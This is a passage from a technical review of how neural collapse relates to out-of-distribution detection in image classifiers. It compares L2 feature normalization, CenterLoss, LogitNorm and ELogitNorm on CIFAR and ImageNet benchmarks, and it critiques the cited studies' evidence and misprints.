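DDU needs no novel images at any stage. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and images of house numbers as the novel inputs, its density score averaged an AUROC of 0.979 over 25 training runs, compared with 0.944 for the softmax entropy of an ordinary network.

DDU does not control how the class clusters lie relative to one another. Haas and colleagues point out that the clusters can be loose and uneven, and only far enough apart for the last layer to separate the classes. They expected a density score to work better on tight clusters at the corners of a simplex, because a network that has learned to map known inputs into a few small regions should tend to map unfamiliar inputs outside them. But they suspected that pushing classes as far apart as possible would be a mistake,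 because similar classes should be allowed to stay closer together.

### Faster collapse through L2 normalization

Neural collapse normally takes a long time to develop, and DDU's standard schedule is 350 epochs. Haas and colleagues try to speed it up with a single change, L2 normalization of each feature before it enters the last layer:

f_c = w_c · (h/‖h‖) + b_c

The network normalizes its features throughout training. An ordinary network can raise the logit of the correct class by lengthening a feature without changing its direction. When features are normalized, the network has to turn them toward that class's weight vector or lengthen the weights. Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features* that normalization also lets practical networks learn better representations sooner.

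Haas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN's images of house numbers as novel inputs. They ran each experiment 15 times, changing only the random seed, which determines choices such as the starting weights. The table gives their comparison with the 350-epoch baseline.

| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs with L2 normalization | 60 | 100 |
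| Share of baseline training time | 17% | 29% |
| Mean AUROC | higher | about 0.01 lower |
| AUROC of the worst seed | 0.047 higher | 0.024 higher |
| Mean accuracy | 0.008 lower | higher |

The gain for the worst seed matters because users typically train one network and cannot know whether that run is a bad one. The minimum of 15 runs is noisy because a single unlucky baseline network can determine it, but the spread of AUROC across seeds also shrank considerably.

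The normalized networks had collapsed more after 60 epochs than the ordinary ones after 350, by nearly every measure. Ordinary networks stopped at 60 epochs had collapsed about ten times less and were also worse at detecting novel inputs. This fits the idea that collapse helps, but normalization could have improved detection by another route. The detection score is a density computed from Gaussians fitted to the features, and normalization removes all variation in the features' length. That could make the Gaussians fit better even if the features' directions were no more collapsed. Comparing networks with and without normalization cannot separate the two explanations.

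Results from longer training with normalization are also evidence against a simple link between collapse and detection. When Haas and colleagues trained the normalized networks for the full 350 epochs, accuracy rose slightly but AUROC fell by a few points. They therefore recommend short schedules and warn against using validation accuracy to judge when detection is best.

### Collapse and detection over the course of training

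Haas and colleagues also followed 15 ordinary ResNet-18 networks through 350 epochs, recording collapse and AUROC every ten epochs. They measured collapse with the equal-angle measure from NC2, which falls to zero as the class means approach a simplex. Its correlation with AUROC was −0.894, so networks tended to detect novel inputs better when the angles between their class means were more equal.

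A correlation this strong can arise even if neither quantity affects the other, because both change as the network learns. Suppose half the measurements come from early in training, with an average AUROC of 0.80 and an average angle measure of 0.30, and half from late in training, with averages of 0.94 and 0.10. Within each half, let the two quantities vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. The correlation over all measurements is still −0.88, but only because late networks differ from early ones in both respects.

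One common cause is the cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) at epoch 150, when AUROC and accuracy both jumped. The evidence is also weaker than 525 independent measurements would provide, because the data come from only 15 independently trained networks, each measured 35 times.

A better test is to measure the correlation between collapse and detection after the network has learned the basics. In the 2022 draft, Haas and colleagues report that this correlation disappears between epochs 150 and 350, and that detection can get worse as collapse continues. In the revised version, they instead describe collapse as strongly correlated with detection and the late decline as slight, less than 0.05 in AUROC on average. The study's main gains are also below 0.05, so that limit is not small by comparison.

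### Training on the collapse measures alone

Haas and colleagues tested whether collapse itself changes detection. They took the 15 ordinary ResNet-18 networks at epoch 50, when accuracy and AUROC had reached noisy plateaus, and trained two copies of each for 20 more epochs. The control copy kept the cross-entropy loss, while the other replaced it with a sum of collapse measures.

Haas and colleagues built this loss as an unweighted sum of six of the seven quantities that Papyan and colleagues use to track collapse. Two of the six are NC1 and the self-duality measure. The other four are the measures of equal length and equal angles, each computed once for the class means and once for the weight vectors. The loss leaves out the seventh quantity, NC4, which is a count of images and so has no useful gradient for training.

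After two epochs, AUROC had risen by an average of 0.038 with the collapse loss and 0.008 in the controls. (A figure caption gives the larger gain as 0.38, but this is a misprint, since the stated ratio between the two gains is 4.75.) The controls' average gain never exceeded 0.017 over the full 20 epochs. After seven epochs on the collapse loss, nearly all the networks were doing worse than at their peak.

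Both copies started from the same weights, trained for the same time and used the same reduced learning rate (a tenth of the original, then a hundredth after ten epochs), so differences in these cannot explain the early gain. Better classification does not explain it either, because accuracy and cross-entropy stayed fairly stable in the networks trained on the collapse loss. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence than the correlation did that something about the switch to the collapse loss improved detection.

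But the switch both removed cross-entropy and added the collapse measures. A third group trained on both losses together would have helped separate these effects. The six measures also changed together, so the gain could come from tighter clusters, more equal angles or better alignment with the weights. Batch size, the number of images used for each weight update, may also have differed. The appendix lists 2,048 for the "NC intervention models" and 1,024 for all others, so it is unclear which size the controls used.

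The starting point also limits the result. At epoch 50 the networks had not yet reached the first learning-rate cut of the standard schedule, and the reported gains are relative to their performance at that point. The gains show that some collapse helped partly trained ResNet-18 networks detect novel inputs with a density score, but not that forcing further collapse on a fully trained network would help, or that a different score would benefit.

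### Why detection declined again

Haas and colleagues attribute the decline to feature collapse, in which the collapse loss eventually pulls novel images into the class clusters along with the known ones. To test this, they ranked the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the novel images together by score and counted every novel image in the top 10,000 as a false positive.

| Continued training | Epochs | Average increase in false positives |
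|---|---|---|
| Collapse loss only | 20 | more than 500 |
| Cross-entropy with L2 normalization, from epoch 60 to 150 | 90 | 54 |
| Cross-entropy without L2 normalization, from epoch 350 to 500 | 150 | 20 at most |

The SVHN test set has 26,032 images, so 500 false positives are about 2% of it. The number of false positives first fell and then rose as the spread within classes kept shrinking. Haas and colleagues conclude that novel images were collapsing into the class means.

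This explanation is plausible, but the count does not prove it. Each novel image that enters the top 10,000 pushes out a known one, so the count also rises if novel features stay where they are and some known test images lose their high scores. This could well happen under a collapse loss, which tightens the training clusters used to fit the Gaussians, while the features of test images may stay more spread out. Measuring the distances from novel features to the class means before and after the decline would distinguish the two explanations.

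The collapse loss harmed detection far more than extended training with cross-entropy, even though Haas and colleagues found similar values of the collapse measures in both cases. Networks with about the same measured collapse can therefore differ in how well they detect novel inputs, as the geometry predicts. A network's measured collapse also did not predict its best AUROC, although different networks reached their best results in a similar range of collapse.

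NC1 cannot capture some of the information that is useful for detection. Haas and colleagues split the variation of the CIFAR-10 training features into 512 perpendicular directions, ordered by size. The first ten directions held nearly all the variation of the known data. Images of house numbers varied much more than known test images in the other 502. Detection was worse in every case when they fitted their Gaussians to the ten logits, which discard most of this information, instead of the 512-entry feature.

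A loss built from collapse measures does not directly reward a network for preserving such differences. It is not known whether the collapse loss erased them, but if it did, that would explain a decline in AUROC that does not show up in the collapse measures.

### How one study came to support both sides

Ben Ammar and colleagues read the study favourably, and the results for L2 normalization, the correlation over all of training, and the first two epochs of the intervention support that reading. Ray also cites the study for the benefits of early collapse, but later in the same paper argues against tight clusters.

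*Beyond the Class Subspace* cites the study for the claim that representations close to neural collapse harm detection, and adds that L2 normalization partly mitigates the harm. The first claim fits the decline after seven epochs on the collapse loss, the results from the late stage of ordinary training, and the drop in AUROC when normalized networks trained for 350 epochs. The second is harder to reconcile with the study, because normalization made networks collapse sooner. Its best support is that extended training with normalization increased false positives much less than the collapse loss did. But that comparison changes the loss as well as the normalization, and false positives increased even less in ordinary networks without normalization.

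Detection improved as partly trained networks collapsed, then got worse as training kept pushing them toward collapse. Both citations leave out half of this result. Most of the evidence comes from one network design, one density score and one pair of datasets, so the level of collapse at which detection peaks may differ in other settings.

### CenterLoss and tighter clusters

Ray's 2026 study tests a more common way to tighten clusters. CenterLoss adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

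L = cross-entropy + α · (1/N) Σ_i ‖h_i − m_{y_i}‖²

Here N is the number of training examples, h_i is the feature of example i, y_i is its class, and m_{y_i} is a centre for that class. The network learns the centres together with its weights. The strength α was 0.01. The pull on each feature is proportional to its distance from the class centre.

CenterLoss resembles variability collapse but is not the same as neural collapse. It has no term for the angles between classes, and a network can reduce it without changing the shape of the clusters. If all features and centres shrink to half their length, the penalty falls to a quarter, but NC1 stays the same. Ray reports that the clusters did become tighter in relative terms, with the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them rising from 2.5 to 7.5. Ray does not report measures of equal angles or self-duality.

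Ray's detector is more elaborate than a score computed from a standard network's final feature. It uses a ResNet-18 that combines 128 values from an early stage, which tend to capture texture and colour, with 512 values from the last stage. A small extra layer turns them into a single 512-entry feature, which goes to both the classifier and the detector. The detector normalizes this feature to length one and computes three numbers: a Mahalanobis distance, the similarity to the closest class mean, and the softmax entropy. A second small network, the calibration head, turns these into the final score.

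The calibration head was trained on known images plus 2,000 images of random noise and 5,000 SVHN images of house numbers. Ray kept those 5,000 images out of the test, but the test still included other SVHN images. The AUROC values therefore describe a partly supervised detector, unlike the DDU score, which uses no novel images.

Ray compared networks with and without CenterLoss for a single seed, and repeated only the version with CenterLoss for five seeds.

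| Novel inputs | With CenterLoss, one seed | Without CenterLoss, same seed | With CenterLoss, five seeds (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.9163 | 0.9372 | 0.9233 ± 0.0134 |
| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | 0.8955 | 0.9079 | 0.8930 ± 0.0039 |
| Random noise | 0.9980 | 1.0000 | 0.9848 ± 0.0213 |
| Average | 0.9366 | 0.9483 | 0.9337 ± 0.0085 |

The difference in average AUROC is 0.0117. If networks without CenterLoss vary as much between seeds as those with it, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.012, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. Using the same seed for both runs does little to reduce this variation, because the different losses soon lead to different weights. The best of the five CenterLoss runs reached 0.9448, only 0.0035 below the single run without it.

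The CIFAR-100 result is stronger than the average. Without CenterLoss, AUROC was 0.9079, nearly four standard deviations above the five-seed mean with CenterLoss. A standard deviation from five runs is a rough estimate, and there is only one run without the penalty. But CIFAR-100 was not used to train the calibration head, and its photographs resemble the known data more than house numbers do. If CenterLoss harms detection, this study's best evidence for it comes from novel inputs that resemble the known data.

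House numbers in the calibration data seem to have made little difference. Ray made another version, with CenterLoss, whose calibration head was trained only on noise. Its AUROC on SVHN was 0.9222, slightly higher than the 0.9163 of the version calibrated with house numbers. Ray's text describes a drop to 0.8914, but in the results table that number is for CIFAR-100.

The early-stage features had a larger effect in the direction Ray expected. With CenterLoss, removing them lowered AUROC on SVHN from 0.9163 to 0.8988 but barely changed it on CIFAR-100. Texture and colour plausibly help to tell house numbers from photographs of animals and vehicles, but help less when the novel images are also photographs of objects. This comparison also used only one seed. Ray did not test a network without CenterLoss that used only last-stage features, so the experiments do not show how the penalty affects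 a standard ResNet-18.

Ray suggests that CenterLoss squeezes the classes together, so that a novel feature halfway between two class means is no longer far from either. The accompanying proof assumes that the within-class covariance has become negligible beside the small constant ε = 0.00001 that Ray adds to make it invertible. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the midpoint to either mean is then

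(Δ/2)² / ε

where Δ is the distance between the means. If the ten class means have length one and form a simplex, Δ is about 1.49 and this distance is about 56,000. Training features in 512 dimensions have an average squared distance of at most 512 from their own class mean, so the midpoint would be very easy to detect. It becomes hard to detect only if the means move close together, but Ray's own ratio shows that separation increased relative to spread. An unstable covariance matrix, Ray's other suggestion, is more plausible, but the study does not test it separately.

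Ray's networks trained for at most 40 epochs, with early stopping, so they were probably well short of the terminal phase. The study therefore compares looser and tighter clusters in partly trained networks. Haas and colleagues' intervention also began in partly trained networks. The two studies suggest different conclusions, but they use different losses, features and detectors. Haas and colleagues' loss rewards wide, equal angles between classes as well as tight clusters, whereas CenterLoss rewards only tightness.

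### Adding separation between classes

*How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2022) examines tightness and separation with two loss terms. A compactness term pulls each normalized feature toward its class's prototype, a direction that represents the class, and away from the prototypes of other classes. A dispersion term pushes the prototypes apart. Together, the two terms encourage something close to the first two properties of neural collapse.

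In tests with a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, the compactness term alone gave good classification accuracy (75.19%). Adding the dispersion term raised average AUROC for detecting novel inputs by 2%. Dispersion alone did poorly at both classification and detection, as expected, because pushing prototypes apart does not train the network to match images to their classes.

This supports the view that tight clusters are not enough and that the arrangement of the classes also matters. It does not show whether compactness helps or harms detection, because removing the compactness term also removed the signal that trained the networks to classify. It also does not explain why Ray found a drop with CenterLoss, since the compactness term here already includes some separation.

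Another way to strengthen collapse is to build it into the network. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* uses a layer fixed to the shape of a simplex ETF and reports that stronger collapse improves detection but makes features less useful for other data.

### Training for longer

The simplest way to strengthen collapse is to train for longer, and several studies have measured how this affects detection. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 for different numbers of epochs. Accuracy rose with longer training, but detection of house numbers as novel inputs seemed to drop beyond 200 epochs. AUROC also varied much more than accuracy between runs, so a small drop in a few networks would be weak evidence of a real effect.

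*Unleashing Mask* (2023) found a similar pattern within single training runs. A network detected novel inputs better at some middle stage than at the end of training, although its accuracy was still lower. This seems to conflict with earlier findings that more accurate classifiers are better detectors, but the paper argues that those findings compare different networks, while its own compares stages of one network. A DenseNet-101 can be both more accurate and better at detection than a weaker design, even if both networks were better detectors halfway through training than at the end.

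The decline also occurs with text. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) fine-tuned pretrained language models as text classifiers and tested detection at several points during training. Longer training worsened detection for every combination of model and score except the Mahalanobis score on one model. The false positive rate worsened more than AUROC, which suggests that much of the decline was among inputs near the threshold.

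These three studies relate detection to training time and accuracy, not to a measure of collapse. Further training also changes the size of the weights and the network's confidence, and usually uses a lower learning rate, so collapse is only one possible cause of the decline. The effect also varies in size. When Haas and colleagues extended ordinary training from 350 to 500 epochs, they found at most 20 additional false positives on average, far fewer than the collapse loss produced in 20 epochs.

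A different training recipe can also raise accuracy, without more epochs. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways, using 21 detectors and eight sets of novel images. Detection improved with accuracy at first, then declined among networks whose advanced recipes had raised accuracy above the standard recipe's. Choosing the most accurate network may therefore worsen detection, whether or not collapse is the reason.

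## Regularizers that act on feature length and logits

The length of a feature, ‖h‖, is an appealing detection score because it requires no stored training features or covariance matrix. A novel image should contain few of the patterns a network has learned to respond to, so its feature should be short. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) measures length in the block of the network that best separates known images from altered versions of them. The length of the final feature works less well in ordinary networks. Haas and colleagues argued in 2024 that neural collapse causes this, and proposed a change to training that makes length much more informative. Other researchers have normalized the logits instead, with more mixed results.

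### Why collapse evens out feature lengths

Cross-entropy loss depends on a feature's length as well as its direction. In the three-class example, where each weight vector is five times its class mean, a feature at its class mean has a loss of 0.001. Halving its length raises the loss to 0.046, while lengthening it by half lowers the loss by at most 0.001. Two features with lengths 0.5 and 1.5 therefore have an average loss of 0.023, about twenty times that of two features of length 1.

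If no feature can be longer than ρ, the average loss over C equally large classes has a lower limit, which Haas and colleagues take from earlier theory:

loss ≥ log(1 + (C − 1) exp(−ρ‖W‖√C / (C − 1)))

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared weights in the last layer. The loss reaches this limit only if each class collapses to one point, these points form a simplex ETF, and all features have length ρ. Feature length then does not distinguish one training image from another.

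The limit does not apply to novel images. Haas and colleagues suggest that a network equalizes feature lengths by becoming insensitive to image content, which would give novel images features of about the same length. In ordinary ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, average lengths were similar for CIFAR-10 images, house numbers, scrambled images and random noise. In *T2FNorm*, Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023) measured a small difference in their own ResNet-18, with average lengths of 6.16 for known images and 5.43 for novel ones.

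However, feature length in ordinary networks became more useful with training. With house numbers as novel inputs, its AUROC was 0.656 after 60 epochs and 0.778 after 350, though the longer training produced much more collapse. With CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.771 to 0.810. Lengths can become more uniform and still separate known from novel images better, because AUROC depends only on their order. Collapse may limit the signal in feature length, but these results do not show that collapse erases it.

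### Normalizing in training and measuring length afterwards

The remedy in the 2024 paper takes two lines of code. The network divides each feature by its length before the last layer, as in the earlier experiments on faster collapse, but the detection score is the feature's original length. Regmi and colleagues independently proposed nearly the same method.

Feature normalization came from face recognition. *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* (2017) reports that feature length reflected the quality of a face image, and fixes the length so that quality matters less when comparing faces. However, the discarded length is useful for detecting novel inputs.

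Normalization frees the length because the loss L now depends only on a feature's direction. Multiplying the feature by any positive number t changes nothing:

L(th) = L(h)

Differentiating both sides with respect to t, at t = 1, gives

h · ∇L(h) = 0

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the feature. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step δ along it gives a new length of

‖h + δ‖ = √(‖h‖² + ‖δ‖²)

The feature (1, 0) has length 1. A perpendicular step of 0.5 moves it to (1, 0.5) and increases its length to √1.25, or about 1.118. This turns its direction by 27 degrees, which can lower the loss. The added length does not affect the loss because it is not passed to the last layer.

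Growth slows as features get longer. The chain rule gives

∇L(h) = (I − zzᵀ) g / ‖h‖, with z = h/‖h‖

where I is the identity matrix and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the normalized feature z. A feature of length 10 gets a tenth of the gradient of a feature of length 1 in the same direction. *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (2018) points out that training therefore concentrates on low-quality images, which tend to have short features. If every step stayed at 0.5, a feature of length 1 would reach 5.1 after 100 steps. If the steps shrink in proportion to 1/‖h‖, it reaches only about 2.7.

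The derivation shows that feature lengths can grow, but not that they must, or that novel images will have shorter features. Updates to the shared weights also change the features of other images, and weight decay tends to shrink all features. In Regmi and colleagues' networks, which used weight decay, normalization made features shorter. Average lengths with normalization were 0.90 for known images and 0.15 for novel ones. The ratio between them still rose from 1.13 to 6.0, so the method evidently does not require features to grow.

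Haas and colleagues suggest that weight updates favour patterns shared by many training images, so images with these patterns get long features and novel images that lack them keep short ones. In support, they found that the training images with the longest final features were those whose features had changed most during training. But they measured change as the squared distance between a feature's positions in successive epochs. If two features turn through the same angle, the longer one moves further, so part of this relationship follows from the measurement. They leave the causal question to future work.

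Feature directions still collapse under normalization. Yaras, Wang and their colleagues proved, in the unconstrained features model, that neural collapse is the only global optimum when all features and weight vectors have fixed length. Normalization maps the features (1, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0) to the same vector, so they produce the same training loss.

### How well feature length works

The table gives AUROC for feature length in networks trained on CIFAR-10, first without normalization and then with it. The ResNet rows compare networks trained for the same number of epochs.

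| Network | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 60 epochs | 0.656 → 0.974 | 0.771 → 0.887 | 89.8% → 92.6% |
| ResNet-18, 350 epochs | 0.778 → 0.960 | 0.810 → 0.897 | 93.7% → 93.4% |
| ResNet-50, 350 epochs | 0.858 → 0.961 | 0.777 → 0.889 | 93.8% → 94.6% |
| VGG16 | 0.824 → 0.958 | 0.844 → 0.884 | 92.4% → 92.0% |
| Compact transformer | 0.622 → 0.920 | 0.709 → 0.897 | 96.4% → 96.4% |
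| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.821 → 0.884 | 0.822 → 0.855 | 88.2% → 89.2% |

For ResNet-18 at 60 epochs, FPR95 fell from 92.9% to 14.8% on house numbers and from 80.6% to 55.4% on CIFAR-100. The detector still accepted more than half of the CIFAR-100 images as known.

The gain was smallest for ConvNeXt-Tiny, whose FPR95 on house numbers was still 68.9%. Haas and colleagues trained it with AdamW, the optimizer that produced weaker collapse in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Weaker collapse might have left more information in the ordinary network's feature lengths, and so less room for improvement, but ConvNeXt-Tiny also differs from the other networks in design and had the lowest accuracy.

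These comparisons score both the normalized and the ordinary networks by feature length, which is a weak score for an ordinary network. Mukhoti and colleagues' density score, with its own training method, did slightly better on both novel datasets than any network in the table. Normalization therefore makes length, which takes very little compute, nearly as good as a more elaborate score, but the table does not show that it improves on the best available detector. Haas and colleagues say that the method is not state of the art.

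The results also depend on the known data. With German traffic signs as the known data, ResNet-18's AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.505 to 0.956. With TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the same score rose from 0.657 to 0.854. However, AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.635 to 0.620, and accuracy fell from 46.5% to 39.9%. ResNet-50 showed the same pattern.

Haas and colleagues limit their claim to some architectures and datasets. They expect the link between familiarity and feature length to depend on network capacity, data complexity, batch size and class balance. They say the method does not require neural collapse, and speculate that feature length may work better without normalization in networks whose features do not reach equal lengths.

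### When to discard length

In large pretrained networks, feature length can be a misleading sign of novelty. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that in networks trained on ImageNet, natural novel images often had longer features than known ones, while random noise usually had shorter ones. A detector that rejects inputs with short features would catch most of the noise but miss many of the natural novel images.

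Length also distorted the Mahalanobis score in most of these networks. In one of them, a SwinV2, Müller and Hein rescaled the features of novel images without changing their direction. Doubling the lengths removed every false positive, while halving them made the detector accept all the novel images as known. Lengths varied so much within and between classes that the single covariance matrix described the features badly, and even a feature at the origin counted as typical. Dividing all features by their length before computing the score reduced average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% over 44 networks and improved results in all but three.

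Regmi and colleagues found the opposite in networks trained with normalization, where also normalizing features for scoring raised average FPR95 from 19.7% to 48.7%. They used maximum softmax probability, which depends on feature length differently from the Mahalanobis score. The results are compatible because length was mostly a nuisance in the pretrained networks but carried much of the signal in theirs. Whether to discard length therefore depends on both the score and how the network was trained.

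### Logit normalization

Logit normalization, or LogitNorm, applies the same idea one layer later. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* that a network can keep reducing its loss on correctly classified examples by making the logits larger. If the first class is correct, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give it a probability of 0.67 and a loss of 0.41. Doubling the logits leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the probability to 0.87 and cuts the loss to 0.14. Over training, the logits grow for both known and novel images, and the network makes very confident predictions on both.

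LogitNorm divides the vector of logits f by its length during training:

loss = −log [exp(f_y / (τ‖f‖)) / Σ_j exp(f_j / (τ‖f‖))]

Here y is the correct class and τ is a constant called the temperature. If τ is too large, the loss cannot get close to zero even for a perfect prediction. With ten classes and τ = 1, the loss stays above 0.79, so Wei and colleagues use τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10. At test time they compute softmax from the original logits, so the length of the logit vector affects the confidence.

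In a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average FPR95 of maximum softmax probability over six novel datasets from 49.5% to 15.7%, with almost no change in accuracy. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the average fell less, from 79.8% to 58.5%, and FPR95 on photographs of scenes barely changed, from 81.1% to 80.2%.

Penalizing logit length directly does not have this effect. The table shows Wei and colleagues' comparison, with CIFAR-10 as the known data. The logit lengths for novel images come from pictures of house numbers, and AUROC is averaged over the six datasets.

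| Training loss | Logit length, known | Logit length, novel | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 0.916 |
| Cross-entropy with length penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 0.733 |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 0.969 |

The penalty shortened all logits by about the same factor and made detection much worse. LogitNorm also shortened them, but it shortened the logits of novel images far more than those of known images. Small logits therefore don't help detection unless their lengths also differ between known and novel images.

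### Fewer dimensions and features near the origin

LogitNorm works badly with some other detectors, such as DICE, which ignores the less important weights of the last layer. In Regmi and colleagues' DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, DICE had an average FPR95 of 30.3% with cross-entropy, 73.9% with LogitNorm and 20.0% with normalized features. They attribute the failure to LogitNorm making the last layer's weights small and uniform, which gives irrelevant parts of a feature more influence on the logits.

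Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found that LogitNorm concentrated the variation of CIFAR-10 training features in a few directions and left almost none in many others. They also found that the features of novel inputs gathered near the origin. This tendency already exists with cross-entropy, and they argue that LogitNorm strengthens it. They call both effects feature collapse, though neither requires a novel input to have the same feature as a known one.

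A novel feature near the origin is easy to detect by its short length or the classifier's low confidence. It is harder to detect with a score that treats the origin as typical, as the Mahalanobis score did for the SwinV2 model that Müller and Hein studied. The loss of dimensions matters more for detectors that use the residual subspace.

Feature normalization and LogitNorm both make the features of known inputs longer relative to those of novel inputs. In Regmi and colleagues' networks, the ratio of known to novel feature length was 6.0 with feature normalization and 2.8 with LogitNorm, compared with 1.13 with cross-entropy. A regularizer can therefore let directions collapse while preserving or even improving the length signal. However, LogitNorm loses information in other directions, and the length penalty loses both that information and most of the length signal.

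### ELogitNorm

Ding and colleagues propose an extended version, ELogitNorm, which divides the logits by the feature's average distance to the decision boundaries. A decision boundary is the set of features for which two classes have equal logits. If m is the predicted class, the average distance is

D(h) = (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{i≠m} |(w_m − w_i) · h + b_m − b_i| / ‖w_m − w_i‖

and the loss is

−log [exp(f_y / D(h)) / Σ_j exp(f_j / D(h))]

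There is no temperature to choose. In the three-class example, the feature (1, 0, 0) has logits of 5, −2.5 and −2.5, and the weight vectors are 8.66 apart. Its distance to each of the two boundaries is 7.5/8.66, so D = 0.866.

When the constants b_c are zero, doubling this feature doubles both the logits and D, so the loss stays the same. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the feature, and the loss does not constrain the feature's length, as with feature normalization. The loss still favours a simplex. If the weight vectors are equally far apart, a correctly classified feature has the lowest loss when it is equally far from all its boundaries, as it is at the corners of a simplex.

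The measured results are better evidence for the method than Ding and colleagues' explanation of its benefit, which compares where each divisor reaches zero. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, D is zero throughout a 503-dimensional space, while feature length is zero only at the origin. But LogitNorm divides by the length of the logits, which they approximate by feature length. If the constants are zero, the logits are also zero throughout the residual subspace, for instance at (0, 0, 1) in the example, so the contrast comes largely from the approximation.

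They tested six post-hoc detectors on ResNet-18 networks: maximum softmax; nearest neighbours; ReAct, which caps unusually large feature entries; GEN, which uses all the softmax probabilities; fDBD, which uses distances to decision boundaries; and SCALE, which rescales features. The table gives average AUROC with cross-entropy and then with ELogitNorm.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
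|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.880 → 0.924 | 0.907 → 0.966 | 0.803 → 0.797 | 0.778 → 0.845 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 → 0.921 | 0.930 → 0.965 | 0.802 → 0.801 | 0.824 → 0.828 |
| ReAct | 0.871 → 0.923 | 0.904 → 0.968 | 0.808 → 0.780 | 0.804 → 0.850 |
| GEN | 0.882 → 0.924 | 0.914 → 0.967 | 0.813 → 0.790 | 0.797 → 0.846 |
| fDBD | 0.906 → 0.919 | 0.932 → 0.969 | 0.812 → 0.795 | 0.801 → 0.854 |
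| SCALE | 0.826 → 0.924 | 0.865 → 0.969 | 0.810 → 0.789 | 0.814 → 0.849 |

(The averages here come from the results for individual datasets. For maximum softmax and nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10, the paper prints averages up to 0.005 higher.)

With CIFAR-10 as the known data, every detector improved. With CIFAR-100, every detector improved on far novel images but got worse on near ones, though the nearest-neighbour detector got only slightly worse. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, four of the six detectors also got worse on near images. The supplement's statement that ELogitNorm consistently improves both near and far detection is therefore wrong.

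ELogitNorm's advantage over LogitNorm also varies. On CIFAR-10 with maximum softmax, *OpenOOD v1.5* reports an AUROC for LogitNorm of 0.923 on near images and 0.967 on far ones, practically the same as ELogitNorm. On the full ImageNet-1K, ELogitNorm did better, with 0.769 against 0.746 on near images and 0.932 against 0.915 on far ones. Cross-entropy scored 0.760 on near images and 0.852 on far ones, so LogitNorm made near detection worse and ELogitNorm improved it slightly.

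ELogitNorm's effect on accuracy depends on the dataset and the length of training. On ImageNet-200, it matched cross-entropy after 90 epochs, at 86.39% against 86.37%. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy after 100 epochs was 94.47%, compared with 95.06% for cross-entropy and 94.30% for LogitNorm. After 200 epochs, ELogitNorm reached 95.11% and cross-entropy 95.10%. On CIFAR-100, the longer training narrowed the gap to cross-entropy from 0.58 to 0.10 percentage points. The detection results for both CIFAR datasets come from the 100-epoch setting, in which ELogitNorm was still slightly less accurate than cross-entropy.

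## Weakening collapse in one layer and forcing it in another

Networks trained with feature normalization, LogitNorm or ELogitNorm use the same final features for every task. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), Harun, Gallardo and Kanan argue that one set of features is not enough if the network must also learn new classes later. They report that stronger collapse in a layer makes its features better for detecting novel inputs, while weaker collapse makes them better for learning new classes. Their network therefore has a separate layer for each task. A regularizer weakens collapse in the earlier layer, and a block of fixed weights is meant to strengthen it in the later one.

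A system that keeps encountering new kinds of objects needs to do both tasks, because it has to detect that an object is new and then learn to recognise it.

### Learning new classes from old features

Transfer learning reuses a trained network for classes that were absent from its training data. Researchers often test this with a linear probe. They keep the network's weights fixed, feed it labelled images of new classes, such as species of flowers, and record the features at one layer. They train a single linear layer to predict the new labels from those features. The transfer error is the share of test images that this linear layer gets wrong.

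A probe is trained on labelled examples of the novel classes, but a detector is not. If a network maps all flowers to one point far from every known class, detection is perfect, but no probe can distinguish a rose from a tulip. If the network places each species near a different known class, a probe can do well while a detector fails.

Late layers tend to lose information that a probe needs to classify new classes. When Harun and colleagues trained probes at successive layers, accuracy on the known classes kept rising with depth, but accuracy on new classes rose only until collapse set in and then fell. This fits the earlier tunnel effect hypothesis that the last layers of a deep network mostly compress features in ways that suit the known classes and harm transfer.

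### Why collapse lowers entropy

The regularizer is based on differential entropy, which measures how spread out a continuous distribution is:

H(p) = −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz

A Gaussian with variance ε in each of d directions has entropy (d/2) log(2πeε). In two dimensions, the entropy is −1.77 for ε = 0.01 and −6.37 for ε = 0.0001, and it decreases without bound as ε approaches zero.

Harun and colleagues prove that if the features of every class concentrate at a single point, the entropy of all the features together tends to minus infinity. The proof compares the feature Z with the pair of Z and its class Y. The pair is at least as uncertain as the feature alone, so

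H(Z) ≤ H(Y) + Σ_c π_c H(p_c)

where π_c is the share of class c and p_c is the distribution of its features. The term H(Y) is at most log C, or 4.6 for 100 classes. Every H(p_c) tends to minus infinity, so the whole right-hand side does too.

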